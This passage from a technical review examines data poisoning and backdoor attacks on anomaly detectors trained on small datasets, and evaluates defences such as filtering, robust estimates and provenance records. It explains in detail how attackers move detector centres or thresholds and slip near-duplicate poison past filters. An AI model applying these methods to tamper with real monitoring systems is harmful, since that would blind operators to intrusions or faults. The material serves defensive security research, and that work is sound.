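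The furthest traces did the most damage, reducing accuracy to as low as 0.5 with fewer than one planted trace for every ten normal ones. The test sets contained equal numbers of normal and attack traces, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that accepted everything would also score 0.5, and this is probably what happened, although accuracy alone can't distinguish misses from false alarms. The nearest traces reduced accuracy only above a certain amount, which varied between applications. The optimisation algorithm gave erratic results and did less damage than simply choosing the furthest traces. Zhang and colleagues had adapted it from a method for two-class SVMs, so a better algorithm might do more damage.

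These datasets were unusually small, with 833 normal traces from a Linux web server, 1,348 from a MongoDB database and 248 from a CouchDB database. The researchers trained on 90% of each, so a tenth of the CouchDB training set was about 22 traces. The CouchDB test set had about 25 normal traces and 25 attacks, so each error changed the accuracy by two percentage points.

Some of the damage may come from reusing the same attacks. The MongoDB dataset had 148 attack traces, and the test set needed about 135 of them. That left about 13, but even the lowest poisoning level required about 60. The planted traces must have included repeats or traces from the test set, unless the researchers recorded more than they reported. The CouchDB experiment doesn't have this problem, because it had 173 attack traces and needed at most 70 for testing and poisoning together.

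The one-class SVM collapsed here but lost only 0.07 of its F1 on SWaT, partly because the SWaT team didn't look for the readings that would move its boundary most. The threshold is probably another reason. The SWaT team set the SVM's parameter ν to 1%, so at most 500 of the 50,000 training readings could lie outside the boundary. At the highest level of contamination, about 4,500 of the readings were planted, so the boundary must have enclosed at least 4,000 of those. But the team replaced the SVM's own boundary with a threshold chosen using labelled attacks, which could still separate the planted readings if they scored lower than normal ones. Zhang and colleagues describe no such adjustment. If they used the SVM's own boundary, it had to enclose most of the planted traces whenever their share of the training data was much larger than ν.

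The situation of an owner without labelled attacks is closer to that in the system-call study. The SWaT result shows that the SVM's scores can remain useful after random contamination, but using them requires a good threshold. Zhang and colleagues also proposed a way to clean the training data, and it restored most of the lost accuracy in their tests.

### Traffic designed to mislead PCA

PCA's F1 fell by only 0.05 on SWaT, but it did much worse in an older experiment where the attacker knew how it worked. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, studied a detector for Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. Every five minutes, the detector compared the traffic volumes on 54 links with a pattern learned from the previous week's 2,016 measurements. The attacker controlled one node and planned to flood a particular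 route through the network.

PCA treats the directions of greatest variation as normal. If the attacker sends highly variable junk traffic along the route one week, the detector begins to treat variation on that route as normal and can rebuild the next week's flood well enough to accept it. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Junk that increased traffic on the route's links by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and an increase of 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker increased the junk by about 5% a week for three weeks, the chance of evading detection reached 50%.

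On SWaT, by contrast, the planted readings came from many different attacks, and nobody had chosen them to add variation in one direction. PCA's good result there is evidence of how it handles accidental contamination. Keeping more directions of variation didn't protect the Abilene detector. *Antidote*, a follow-up by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), tested three poisoning schemes against the same type of detector, and all three substantially improved the attacker's chance of success.

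### Two verdicts on retrained autoencoders

The results of two papers with the same lead researcher seem to conflict on whether an attacker can poison autoencoders in industrial control systems. In both papers, the detector's owner regularly retrains it, using only new data that raised no alarm. The attacker knows everything about the detector and can falsify a sensor's readings, but the false values also go to the plant's controller. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular attack, such as reporting a low water level until a tank overflows, without raising false alarms on normal data.

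Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried ten attacks from the SWaT recordings and concluded that the detector was resilient to all of them. No attack succeeded at full size, but four got past the detector when reduced to between 34% and 70% of their original size. One of those four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold, and lowering the threshold stopped it. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three.

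A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that poisoning worked. They tested seven of the same ten attacks. When the autoencoder examined two readings at a time, the simpler of their two methods succeeded with all seven, and five of these needed only one or two planted sequences. With 30 readings at a time, the simpler method still succeeded with six, but needed between 5 and 39 sequences. The more elaborate method succeeded with only four.

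The number of sensors can't explain the disagreement. For two of the attacks, the detectors in both papers modelled the same four sensors, used the same threshold of 0.2 and examined two readings at a time. Poisoning failed in the 2020 paper even when the attacks were reduced to less than half their original size, but one or two planted sequences were enough in the 2021 paper.

The attack data is the most likely explanation. The earlier study used values from the recorded attacks, many of which took a sensor far outside its normal range. In tests on artificial signals, it was especially hard to get a detector to accept such values. The recordings also came from a later period than the training data, when other sensors may have behaved differently, and they didn't include the true readings that the attacker had replaced. Kravchik and colleagues tried to reconstruct those readings but found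 the results too imprecise, so they applied the same types of falsification to normal training data instead.

This isolates the effect of the false readings, which makes the later paper better evidence that poisoning is possible. But it may also make the attack easier than it would be in a real plant, where the controller would respond to the false values by opening valves or starting pumps, and those changes could reveal the attack. Neither paper tested poisoning on a running plant, so the size of this difference is unknown.

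The papers agree that a lower threshold makes poisoning harder. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 increased the number of sequences required and blocked many attacks. The later paper found that a threshold as low as 0.05 would have raised no false alarms on SWaT, so the standard setting was much looser than necessary. An owner with few normal examples would find it harder to establish that such a low threshold won't raise false alarms.

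Examining longer sequences also helped, but reduced overall F1 from 0.85 to 0.83. In a test on artificial signals, running two detectors with different sequence lengths raised the number of planted sequences needed for the larger of two attacks from 5 or 8 to 62. Many other attacks on artificial signals required planted data several times the size of the original training set. Planting that much data would take a long time, and an operator might notice or the plant's normal behaviour might change before it was complete.

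### Hidden triggers

An attacker may want the detector to keep working so that nobody suspects tampering. One way is to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model accept an anomaly it would otherwise flag. In *Backdoor Attack Against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, Cheng and Yuan (2024) planted backdoors in two detectors for computer logs, Deep SVDD and OC4Seq, a related model that also scores shorter parts of each sequence. They trained on 100,000 sequences of 40 log entries, 10,000 of them slightly altered. The altered sequences contained only normal entries, so a search for anomalies in the training data would find nothing suspicious.

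The table compares clean and compromised versions of each detector on two collections of supercomputer logs. The last column gives the share of sequences containing both the trigger and six abnormal entries that the detector accepted as normal.

| Detector and data | F1 without trigger, clean → compromised | Triggered anomalies accepted, clean → compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, BGL | 0.94 → 0.95 | 41% → 87% |
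| Deep SVDD, Thunderbird | 0.96 → 0.96 | 14% → 87% |
| OC4Seq, BGL | 0.93 → 0.96 | 33% → 82% |
| OC4Seq, Thunderbird | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0% → 11% |

In three of the four cases, the compromised detector accepted most triggered anomalies, but its F1 on ordinary data stayed the same or improved, so a test without triggered anomalies would not have revealed the problem. The exception was OC4Seq on Thunderbird. Its miss rate on ordinary anomalies rose from 17% to 29%, and the trigger rarely worked with six abnormal entries. With three abnormal entries, it worked 85% of the time, compared with 5% for the clean version.

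The clean detectors already accepted between 80% and 100% of these sequences when only one entry was abnormal, so an apparent success rate of nearly 100% in that case is due more to the detector's weakness than to the trigger.

This attacker also had much more power than one who can only add data. In Cheng and Yuan's scenario, the outside company hired to train the detector is malicious, and it alters both the training data and the training objective. The experiment is strong evidence of the risk of using a detector trained by someone else, but it doesn't establish that an outsider could plant the same trigger by contributing data alone.

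## Does a small dataset make poisoning easier?

Most of the detectors in those experiments had thousands of training examples. Someone attacking a detector trained on 50 would usually need to plant far fewer points, though they would make up about the same share of the data. The attack would also be harder to notice, and the threshold might depend on a single score.

### Fewer points but the same share

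Suppose an engineer trains the centroid detector once, on n normal examples and i planted ones, and the attacker keeps every planted point within the radius r to avoid notice. The planted points do the most damage if they all lie on the boundary in the target's direction. The mean then moves by a fraction i/(n + i) of the radius, which is the attacker's share of the data.

A shift of 0.18 radii would be just enough to get the hardest exploit in Kloft and Laskov's recorded web traffic past the detector. To cause that shift, an attacker has to plant 18% of the training set, whatever its size, but that is 11 points when n = 50 and 220 when n = 1,000. The share is a little higher than the 15.2% they calculated for a detector that keeps learning, because in a single round of training the attacker can't use one planted point to shift the detector and then plant the next one farther out.

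If the detector keeps learning, a small n also makes the attack faster. For an attacker who supplies 20% of the data, the hardest exploit takes about 1,570 new examples when n = 1,000 but about 78 when n = 50. On a server that receives ten normal requests a minute, the attack would take about two hours when n = 1,000 and about six minutes when n = 50.

The critical fraction is also a less reliable guide when the dataset is small. An attacker who supplies 5% of the data moves the mean by at most 0.053 radii on average, far short of the 0.179 needed for the hardest exploit. But by Kloft and Laskov's variance formula, the long-run standard deviation of the displacement is at most 0.11 radii when n = 50, compared with 0.024 when n = 1,000. If it reaches that limit with 50 examples, a swing of little more than one standard deviation could bring the exploit inside the boundary, though the real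 swings may be smaller.

### Random variation hides the shift

An engineer might look for poisoning by comparing the detector's centre with the centre of an earlier, trusted dataset. The centre of a small dataset varies so much by chance that this comparison reveals little. The table assumes a radius of three standard deviations of the normal data, measured along the line to the target. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between the centres of two clean datasets of the same size.

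| Training examples (n) | Planted points for a shift of 0.058 radii | Planted points for a shift of 0.18 radii | Chance difference between clean centres (radii) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 11 | 0.067 |
| 200 | 13 | 44 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 220 | 0.015 |

Shifting the detector's centre by 0.058 radii is enough for the easiest exploit. That shift is smaller than the usual chance difference when n = 50, but nearly four times the usual chance difference when n = 1,000. In about 11% of clean training sets of 50, chance alone would put the centre at least 0.058 radii too close to the exploit, and the detector would accept the exploit without any poisoning.

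### Experiments on size and contamination

Kravchik and Shabtai tested the effect of training set size directly, though only on artificial signals. They trained autoencoders on different numbers of sine waves and counted the planted signals needed to hide attacks of different sizes. The number rose almost in proportion to the size of the training set, as it does for the centroid detector. To hide an attack of 0.4 on a signal that ranged from −1 to 1, they had to plant more signals than the training set contained. They concluded that poisoning took a long time and very many planted signals unless both the attack and the training set were small.

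They also used this result to design their tests on the SWaT water-treatment data. To save computing time, they retrained the detector on a stretch of data only ten times as long as the attack. Such a short stretch should have helped the attacker, according to their result, so the detector's resistance in those tests is more impressive.

Other researchers have varied size and contamination separately. *FewSOME* (2023) tests an image detector designed for very small training sets, using 2 to 50 images. In a separate experiment, the detector's AUROC was 96% of its best value when anomalies made up 20% of the training images. *Deep One-Class Classification via Interpolated Gaussian Descriptor* (2021) reports one experiment with 20%, 60% or 100% of the usual training images and another with 1%, 5% or 10% contamination. The proposed detector performed well in both, while Deep SVDD's performance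 fell sharply as the training set shrank.

These results are encouraging for accidental contamination, but neither paper used anomalies chosen to mislead the detector. No published experiment appears to have tested several training set sizes, each at several levels of contamination, and counted misses and false alarms for each combination.

The attacker's share of the training data can be a misleading measure for nearest-neighbour detectors, because a few points planted next to the target can defeat them at any n. *ARES* (2022) reports that, for a detector that compares each image with its k nearest neighbours, the same percentage of contamination did more harm in larger training sets, because they contained more anomalies while k stayed the same. The larger sets also contained several kinds of normal image, so size may not explain the whole difference. Collecting more data wouldn't protect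 such a detector unless k increased as well.

### The threshold as a second target

An attacker can also raise the threshold without changing the scores. If the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set, a single planted example with a very high score is enough to raise it. The guaranteed limit on false alarms still holds, since a higher threshold can only reduce them, but the detector now misses every anomaly that scores below the planted example.

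Using the second-highest score protects against one planted example, because the threshold then can't rise above the highest clean score. Using the third-highest protects against two. But a lower threshold needs more data to support the same promise. If the threshold is the k-th highest of m scores, the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% whenever fewer than k of them fall in the top 5% of the distribution of normal scores. The probability of this is

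P = Σ C(m, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(m − j), summed from j = 0 to k − 1,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m scores. For k = 1, this is the earlier rule of 59 examples. For k = 2, the sum also includes the chance that exactly one score falls in the top 5%, so m has to reach 93. For k = 3, it has to reach 124. An engineer with only 59 normal examples therefore has no protection against even one planted score.

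In a large calibration set, the threshold can have a much lower rank. With 10,000 scores and a 5% false-alarm target, the conformal rule uses the 500th-highest score, so an attacker would need about 500 planted examples to control the threshold. But with a target of 1 in 10,000, the rule uses the highest score, and one planted example is enough again.

Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020), in *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, exploited this weakness in a dataset of 22 million events. Their detector looked for unusual pairs of programs, such as a word processor launching a command prompt, and graded each pair using thresholds at the rarest 10% of events, the rarest 1%, and so on. The attacker controlled one of the 247 computers that supplied training data and used it to report fake launches of other rare pairs, to make the attacker's chosen pair look less unusual.

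Kirichenko and colleagues estimate that to move a threshold, an attacker must plant about as many events as lie beyond it, or about 10% of the data for the first threshold and 1% for the next. The strictest thresholds therefore take the fewest planted events to move. In one trial, 9,047 invented launches, or 0.04% of the total, lowered a pair's anomaly category from 50 to 30, a change small enough to pass for ordinary drift. Lowering another pair from 40 to 10 took 345,466 launches, about 1.5% of the total, and the researchers think that monitoring the thresholds would have exposed it.

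Accidental contamination has a similar effect. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied calibration sets that contain m₀ normal examples and m₁ unnoticed anomalies. They proved that the false-alarm rate of the conformal rule is at most

α − [m₁/(m₀ + 1)] × (1 − α − F),

where F is the expected share of those anomalies that score no higher than the threshold. With 95 normal examples, five anomalies that all score above the threshold and a target of 10%, the false-alarm rate is at most 5.3%. An operator might welcome fewer false alarms, but they come from a higher threshold, so the detector also misses more anomalies. Bashari and colleagues saw false-alarm rates below the target on nine datasets. They note that the rate could rise above the target if the contaminating examples had unusually low scores, which an attacker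 could arrange.

### Too little data to notice an attack

Kloft and Laskov's safeguard stops a detector from learning when its false-alarm rate passes a limit, which they set at 0.5% in their experiments. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, an engineer needs 598 normal examples without a single alarm, since 0.995^598 ≈ 5%. Even a detector with a true rate of 0.1% would fail this check 45% of the time. Allowing one alarm means fewer such detectors fail, but it raises the requirement to about 950 examples.

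With only 50 normal examples to test on, an engineer can't reliably tell a poisoned detector from a clean one. If poisoning has raised the false-alarm rate to 2%, four times the 0.5% limit, there is still a 36% chance that none of the 50 examples will trigger an alarm.

An attack can also finish before the check does. A detector that holds 50 examples and learns from each new one will have replaced its contents about 12 times by the time 598 have arrived, and the attack in the earlier calculation needed only 78. Holding new data back until the check is complete, as Kloft and Laskov suggest, solves this problem but makes the detector slower to adapt. They expected the wait to be short because intrusion detectors usually process a lot of traffic. A factory that inspects 200 parts a day would wait three days, and someone would have to confirm that the parts were normal.

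An attacker can also try to keep the false-alarm rate low. Kravchik and colleagues' attack program checked whether each round of poisoning had caused alarms on clean data. If it had, the program added clean sequences to the training data until the alarms stopped, so an engineer who watched only for false alarms would not have noticed the poisoning.

### Tight boundaries and availability attacks

The SWaT experiments showed that a lower threshold leaves less room for planted points, but that lowering it too far causes false alarms. A detector trained on a small dataset may already reject too much normal data.

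An availability attack adds to a detector's false alarms until the operator ignores the detector or turns it off. Poisoning the training data has a longer-lasting effect than sending junk inputs, because ordinary events set off alarms in a poisoned detector.

*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from spam filtering. Attackers send spam full of words that often appear in legitimate email. After retraining on these messages, the filter blocks much more legitimate email. But spam filters learn from labelled examples of both classes, so an attacker can't do quite the same to a detector that learns only from normal data.

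Moving the mean of a one-class detector is an inefficient way to cause false alarms. Suppose normal data follow a bell curve and the detector's boundary gives a 5% false-alarm rate. Shifting the mean by 0.18 times the boundary's radius raises the rate to only 6.4%, because the detector rejects more normal data on one side but less on the other.

An attacker can cause false alarms by making normal data look less varied than it is. Suppose an engineer uses 50 normal readings to set a detector's alarm limits at 1.96 standard deviations from the mean. An attacker who adds 25 readings close to the mean reduces the measured standard deviation by 18%, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 11%. With 1,000 normal readings, the same effect would take 500 planted readings. Searching the training data for anomalies wouldn't reveal the planted readings, because they are closer to the mean than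 most real ones.

The calibration set has the same weakness. Suppose it contains 59 genuine examples and an attacker adds 65 with low scores. The engineer sees 124 examples and sets the alarm threshold at the third-highest score, expecting a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. But because the added scores are all low, the threshold is the third-highest of only 59 genuine scores, and the false-alarm rate has a 43% chance of exceeding 5%.

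### Retraining on dismissed alarms

Frequent false alarms can also enable an integrity attack. If a detector learns only from readings it accepts, each planted point can move the boundary only a limited distance. That limit disappears when operators mark alarms as false and add the readings to the training set, which is a sensible response when the pump's cleaning cycle keeps setting off alarms.

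With six pump readings and a radius of 2, adding an accepted reading can move the mean by at most 2/7 ≈ 0.29. If an operator dismisses the alarm at (11, 4) and adds that reading, the mean moves by 1. An attacker can cause this without access to the training data if the operator has stopped checking alarms closely.

There is little evidence on how often operators reach that point. The survey of anaesthetists mentioned earlier shows that some switch off alarms that are often false, but it doesn't measure how often they dismiss a genuine one. Paudice and colleagues point out that many services learn from user feedback, which attackers could use to poison the training data if they can supply the feedback themselves.

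The effect of such retraining on a detector is easier to measure. In a master's thesis, *Reducing uninteresting anomalies*, van de Werken (2025) looked for a way to stop alarms that users consider irrelevant. One experiment used network records from attacks on connected devices. Port scanning, in which someone probes a network for weaknesses, represented the alarms that users dismiss, and backdoors represented the alarms that matter. The training set had about 3,000 examples, 50 of them scans.

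Before retraining, all four detectors caught every backdoor and every scan. The table shows the results after van de Werken added the 50 scans as normal data, and after SMOTE, an oversampling method that creates artificial examples between real ones, increased them to about 1,500.

| Detector | Scans accepted, 50 added | Scans accepted, oversampled | Backdoors caught, oversampled |
|---|---|---|---|
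| Isolation forest | 0% | 89% | 99.9% |
| Autoencoder | 51% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Variational autoencoder | 48% | 99% | 99.8% |
| One-class SVM | 64% | 92% | 42% |

The 50 scans made up less than 2% of the training data, but they made three of the four detectors accept about half of all scans or more. Two dismissed alarms would make up a similar share of a training set of 100. Oversampling raised the scans' share to about a third. It therefore saves an attacker much of the effort, because it turns a few dismissed alarms into a large part of the training data.

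Detectors can also start missing attacks that nobody dismissed. After oversampling, the one-class SVM missed more than half of the backdoors, although the other detectors hardly changed. In other combinations, the dismissed class closely resembled the important one, and detectors that learned to accept the dismissed class sometimes stopped detecting the important one.

Van de Werken counted it as a success when the detector accepted the scans, because the experiment defined them as irrelevant. But scanning is often the first stage of a real attack, so the same numbers are also a measure of the harm a mistaken dismissal could do. The experiment involved no attacker or real users. The 50 scans were a random sample, and scans chosen to mislead the detector might do more damage.

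### Checking a small dataset by hand

One clear advantage of a small dataset is that people can check all of it. At a minute per example, checking 60 takes an hour. Checking the 395,298 normal readings from SWaT would take one person more than three working years.

Bashari and colleagues propose checking only the calibration examples with the highest scores and removing those that prove to be anomalies. They warn against removing these examples unchecked, because some are normal, and losing those lowers the threshold and causes false alarms. They give 50 examples as a typical checking budget, which would cover most of a calibration set of 59. In a dataset that small, one person could find the single extreme score that would otherwise set the threshold.

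Inspection is less useful against planted points that look ordinary. An inspector may recognise a cracked part in a photograph, but a pump reading of (6, 4) could easily come from a healthy pump, and readings close to the mean look even more normal. The engineer then has to find out which sensor recorded each reading, when, and who could have changed it. Tracing the origin of 60 readings is practical if the trial's records are good.

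That advantage depends on how the engineer collected the data. Sixty readings from one supervised afternoon are easy to trace but leave out most of the pump's normal behaviour. Spreading them over a year covers much more of it but also gives an attacker a year to plant about a dozen. If the detector keeps learning after deployment, the checks have to continue too, and a server that receives ten requests a minute would produce 14,400 examples a day to check.

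## Which defences work when data are scarce?

One person can check 60 readings, but not every batch that arrives after deployment. Automatic filters are meant to replace that check by removing unusual-looking examples before the detector trains on them. In a small dataset, however, they can also remove rare normal behaviour, and they can miss examples that an attacker has made to look normal.

### Removing isolated examples

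Zhang and colleagues cleaned the training data of their poisoned one-class SVM with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions. DBSCAN takes two parameters, a distance ε and a minimum number of neighbours. An example with at least that many others within ε is a core point. Any other example is a border point if it lies within ε of a core point, and an outlier otherwise. If the training set forms a single cluster, the filter deletes the outliers and the SVM trains on the rest. If it forms several, the method requires an expert.

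The method assumes that normal data form one dense region and that planted data lie outside it. On system calls from a Linux server under one type of attack, accuracy was 0.85 before poisoning and 0.84 after poisoning and filtering, whatever the amount of poison. On two databases, filtering restored the original accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report only accuracy, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. Measuring distance as the sum of the differences in each feature lowered accuracy on the Linux data from 0.84 to 0.76. An owner would need labelled attacks to discover this difference.

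The filter required 100 neighbours within a distance of 0.3. The smallest training set in the study had about 223 normal traces and at most 45 planted ones, so the planted traces were too few to form a cluster by themselves. In a training set of 60, no example can have 100 neighbours, so the filter would delete everything.

If the requirement were lowered to five neighbours, the filter would delete a cleaning cycle that appears only three times, and six planted readings close together would form their own cluster. The extra cluster would at least alert the expert, but an attacker could avoid the alert by planting a closely spaced trail of readings from the edge of the normal data to the target. DBSCAN would then find one cluster and no outliers.

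### Filtering one part of the data with a model of another

A detector that trains on an anomaly may learn to accept it, but a detector trained on other data can still flag it. Cretu and colleagues used this idea in 2008, dividing the training data by time and fitting a small "micro-model" to each period. The models then voted on which data to remove. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) explain in *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* that the method assumes an attack appears only in short periods. An attacker who plants a few readings in every period violates that assumption.

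McIntosh and Albu (2026), in *BAAF*, apply a similar method to photographs, but divide them at random:

1. Split the training images into separate groups, usually four, and train a detector on each.
2. Score every image with the three detectors that did not train on it.
3. Fit two bell curves to the scores, one for normal images and one for anomalies, and set the cutoff where they cross.
4. Remove an image if most of the detectors flag it, then train a final detector on the remaining images.

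Eight detectors were tested on the MVTec photographs. When 10% of the training images contained anomalies, filtering the training set raised the average AUROC from 0.762 to 0.933. When the training data were clean, filtering lowered the average from 0.962 to 0.945 because it removed normal images. Training took about five times as long with filtering. The test set included the same anomalies that had contaminated the training set, which made the test particularly hard for the unfiltered detectors.

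The method depends on anomalies in different groups being dissimilar. McIntosh and Albu argue that two randomly drawn anomalies will almost never be so alike that training on one makes a detector accept the other. This is reasonable for accidental defects, since a screw can be scratched almost anywhere. But an attacker can photograph the same scratch six times, and those near-identical anomalies could end up in different groups.

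Suppose the method divides 60 images, including those six near-copies, into four groups of 15. Suppose also that each detector accepts anything very close to one of its training images, as a nearest-neighbour detector does. If the copies land in at least three groups, at least two of the three detectors that score each copy have trained on another copy. At most one detector then flags it, so all six stay in the training set. A random division spreads six copies across at least three groups 93% of the time, compared with 69% for four copies and 39% for three. If a scratch had no copies, all three detectors would flag it and the method would remove it.

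Using more groups makes the attack harder. With eight groups, the copies have to land in at least five for the attack to work. But McIntosh and Albu point out that for the toothbrush, one of MVTec's smaller categories, eight groups leave only seven images to train each detector.

Their results depend somewhat on how similar the anomalies are. One detector's AUROC was 0.883 with two groups and 0.983 with four, and they attribute the difference to anomalies that resembled one another too closely. In another test, the AUROC was still 0.978 when they contaminated the training data mainly with each product's most common type of defect. They conclude that the assumption is a fairly soft requirement. This seems right for accidental contamination, but the test is weak evidence about deliberate copies, because two defects of the same type still differ in shape and position.

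### Watching how an autoencoder learns

In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) look for anomalies by training an autoencoder for only ten rounds and measuring how closely it rebuilds each example after each round. For each example, they calculate how much the change from one round to the next varies. An isolation forest flags examples with unusual values, and any detector can train on the rest.

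The cleaning filter assumes that anomalies are rare and that the autoencoder learns to rebuild them less consistently than normal data. Across ten datasets and several types of detector, cleaning raised F1 by an average of 11.2%. The gains varied widely. On heart recordings, LOF's average F1 rose from 0.16 to 0.70, while an autoencoder's rose only from 0.90 to 0.92. The filter became unreliable when more than about 23% of the data was contaminated.

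The smallest dataset had 4,998 examples, so these results are weak evidence for how the method would perform with a training set of 60. The researchers trained their detectors in batches of 64. If the cleaning step uses the same batch size, 60 examples make a single batch, and the autoencoder gets only ten updates before filtering. The filter kept at least 90% of normal examples, but it removed some even when the data contained no anomalies.

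### What filtering does to 60 clean readings

Losing up to 10% of the normal examples can cause many false alarms if it leaves a rare but healthy state unrepresented. Suppose a pump spends 90% of its time in ordinary operation and 2% in each of five such states. An engineer records 60 readings, none of them poisoned. Six, the expected number, come from rare states: two states appear twice, two appear once, and one is missing. If every reading from the missing state raises a false alarm, the detector will raise about 29 false alarms a day at one reading a minute.

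The engineer then runs a filter that removes the 10% of readings least like the others. It removes all six readings from the rare states. The detector trains on the remaining 54 readings of ordinary operation, and all five rare states now raise false alarms, about 144 a day. Removing six readings at random would have raised the number to only about 35 on average, so almost all of the increase comes from which readings the filter removes.

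Filtering the calibration set can also push the false-alarm rate above its promised limit if the engineer doesn't account for the deleted scores. With 60 clean scores, setting the threshold at the highest one gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. If a filter has already deleted the six highest of those scores, the threshold is actually set at the seventh-highest. The false-alarm rate then averages 11.5% and has a 97% chance of exceeding 5%.

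With so few readings, it is better to inspect the six that the filter flags and keep those that come from a healthy pump. Bashari and colleagues recommend the same kind of inspection for calibration examples.

### Poison that passes the filters

The tests of these three filters didn't include poison designed to get past them. Koh and colleagues tested such poison against five other filters, which protected classifiers trained on labelled examples. The filters looked for examples that were far from their class mean, far from it along the line between the two class means, far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, poorly fitted by the classifier, or outside the main directions of variation. Each filter removed the most suspicious 5% of each class.

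Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%, even with whichever of the five defensive filters worked best. Older attacks that did not account for these filters had failed against them.

The attacks combined two methods. The attacker put many planted examples in almost the same place to get past filters that are sensitive to a few points. Six copies of an example are at distance zero from their fifth-nearest neighbour, so they look more normal than most real data. To get past filters based on a mean, which a few points hardly move, the attacker searched for the most damaging examples within the permitted distance.

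The increases in error don't carry over to one-class detectors, because Koh and colleagues' attacker could choose the labels of the planted examples and set one class against the other, and one-class training data have no such labels. The attacks also did less damage on two other datasets.

Methods of getting past the filters also work against anomaly detectors, because the filters are themselves anomaly detectors fitted to contaminated data. Six copies of the target point planted in the training data pass the nearest-neighbour filter and then make a nearest-neighbour detector accept the target. Points planted just inside a distance limit pass a filter based on the mean and still pull the centre of a centroid detector towards the target. Koh and colleagues also suspect that methods which train several models on different subsets of the data are vulnerable, since these methods also assume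 that poisoned examples fit the model badly.

The attacker in these experiments knew the training data, the test data and the training method. When the attacker didn't have the test data, the strongest attack raised the spam filter's error rate to 19% instead of 24%. When the attacker guessed the training method wrongly, the defence that looks for poorly fitted examples prevented much of the damage. Keeping these details private therefore gives some protection, but not enough to rely on.

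### Estimates that resist extreme values

An engineer can also keep every example and fit the detector with estimates that extreme values barely affect. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to move it as far as they like. A single reading can move a mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is practically zero, while the median's is 50%.

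The stray pump reading at (11, 4) moved the mean far enough for the detector to accept the failing bearing. The median temperature and median vibration both stay at 4, so a detector centred on them still raises an alarm.

On clean data, these resistant estimates are less precise than the mean or standard deviation. The last column of the table shows how many clean readings would give the mean or standard deviation the same precision as each estimate has with 60. The figures are large-sample approximations for data that follow the bell curve.

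| Estimate | Measures | Breakdown point | Equivalent readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | centre | 0% | 60 |
| Mean without the top and bottom 10% | centre | 10% | 57 |
| Median | centre | 50% | 38 |
| Standard deviation | spread | 0% | 60 |
| Width of the middle half of the data | spread | 25% | 22 |
| Median distance from the median | spread | 50% | 22 |

A high breakdown point doesn't prevent smaller shifts, which may be all an attacker needs. If 10% of the data lies three standard deviations from the centre on one side, the mean moves by 0.30 standard deviations, the trimmed mean by 0.21 and the median by 0.14. For a detector trained once with a radius of three standard deviations, using the median instead of the mean raises the share of the data an attacker must plant from 5.8% to 12% for Kloft and Laskov's easiest exploit, and from 18% to 29% for the hardest.

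An attacker who controls 10% of the data can shift the median of every feature by 0.14 standard deviations at once. The total displacement grows with the square root of the number of features, reaching 0.44 with ten features and 1.4 with a hundred. Koh and colleagues note that many traditional robust estimates have errors that grow in this way. Newer methods avoid this by making assumptions about the data's distribution.

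MCD, the robust version of the Mahalanobis detector, estimates the centre and covariance from the most tightly grouped part of the data. With 60 readings and ten features, MCD set to its highest breakdown point estimates 55 covariance entries from only about 35 readings. As the earlier calculations showed, so few readings lead to many false alarms unless the engineer raises the threshold. MCD also lost performance in the SWaT benchmark, even though planted readings made up at most about 9% of the training data.

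Robust estimates of spread can make an availability attack worse. In the earlier example, 25 readings planted near the centre of 50 normal ones raised the false-alarm rate to 11%. The same readings reduce the median distance from the median by 53%, so alarm limits based on that estimate would give a false-alarm rate of about 35%. The estimate resists planted points far from the centre, but it is more sensitive than the standard deviation to points near the centre.

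### Combining several data sources

When data come from several machines or sites, the engineer can limit the influence of each source. Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, tested this on the detector of unusual program launches that a single compromised computer had poisoned. The detector normally adds up how often one program launched another on each computer. Replacing the sum with the median across computers limits the influence of any one computer, as long as most are uncompromised.

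However, most launches occur on only a few computers, so their median count is zero and the detector treats them as if they had never occurred. Likewise, if only two of five pumps had a cleaning cycle, its median count would be zero. Another version discarded the largest counts for each launch before combining the rest, but an attacker could defeat it by spreading the planted launches over a few computers. Giving every computer equal weight sometimes helped the attacker, because it reduced the influence of uncompromised computers with a lot of data. Marchal and colleagues found that these methods severely damaged the detector when the sources differed widely.

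They got better results by checking each computer's contribution before combining it with the others. For each of nine levels of rarity, they calculated the share of launches at that level and the share due to the most frequent launch. They fitted a one-class detector to these 18 numbers from honest computers and discarded contributions it found unusual. One attack added 1,630 launches of a rare pair of programs, which raised one of the shares from about 0.001% to between 1% and 10%.

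This check outperformed the other methods in the experiments, but the researchers had hundreds of honest contributions to study and had designed the 18 numbers around attacks they already knew. A trial with five pumps has five contributions, far too few to fit such a detector. The trial's engineer would have to compare the pumps directly and find out why any of them differed.

### Controls outside the model

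All these methods try to infer from the data alone whether someone has tampered with them. Records of where the data came from can provide further evidence that isn't in the values. If the engineer records which sensor produced each reading, when, and who was responsible, then anyone who finds a reading that was tampered with can identify every other reading from the same source.

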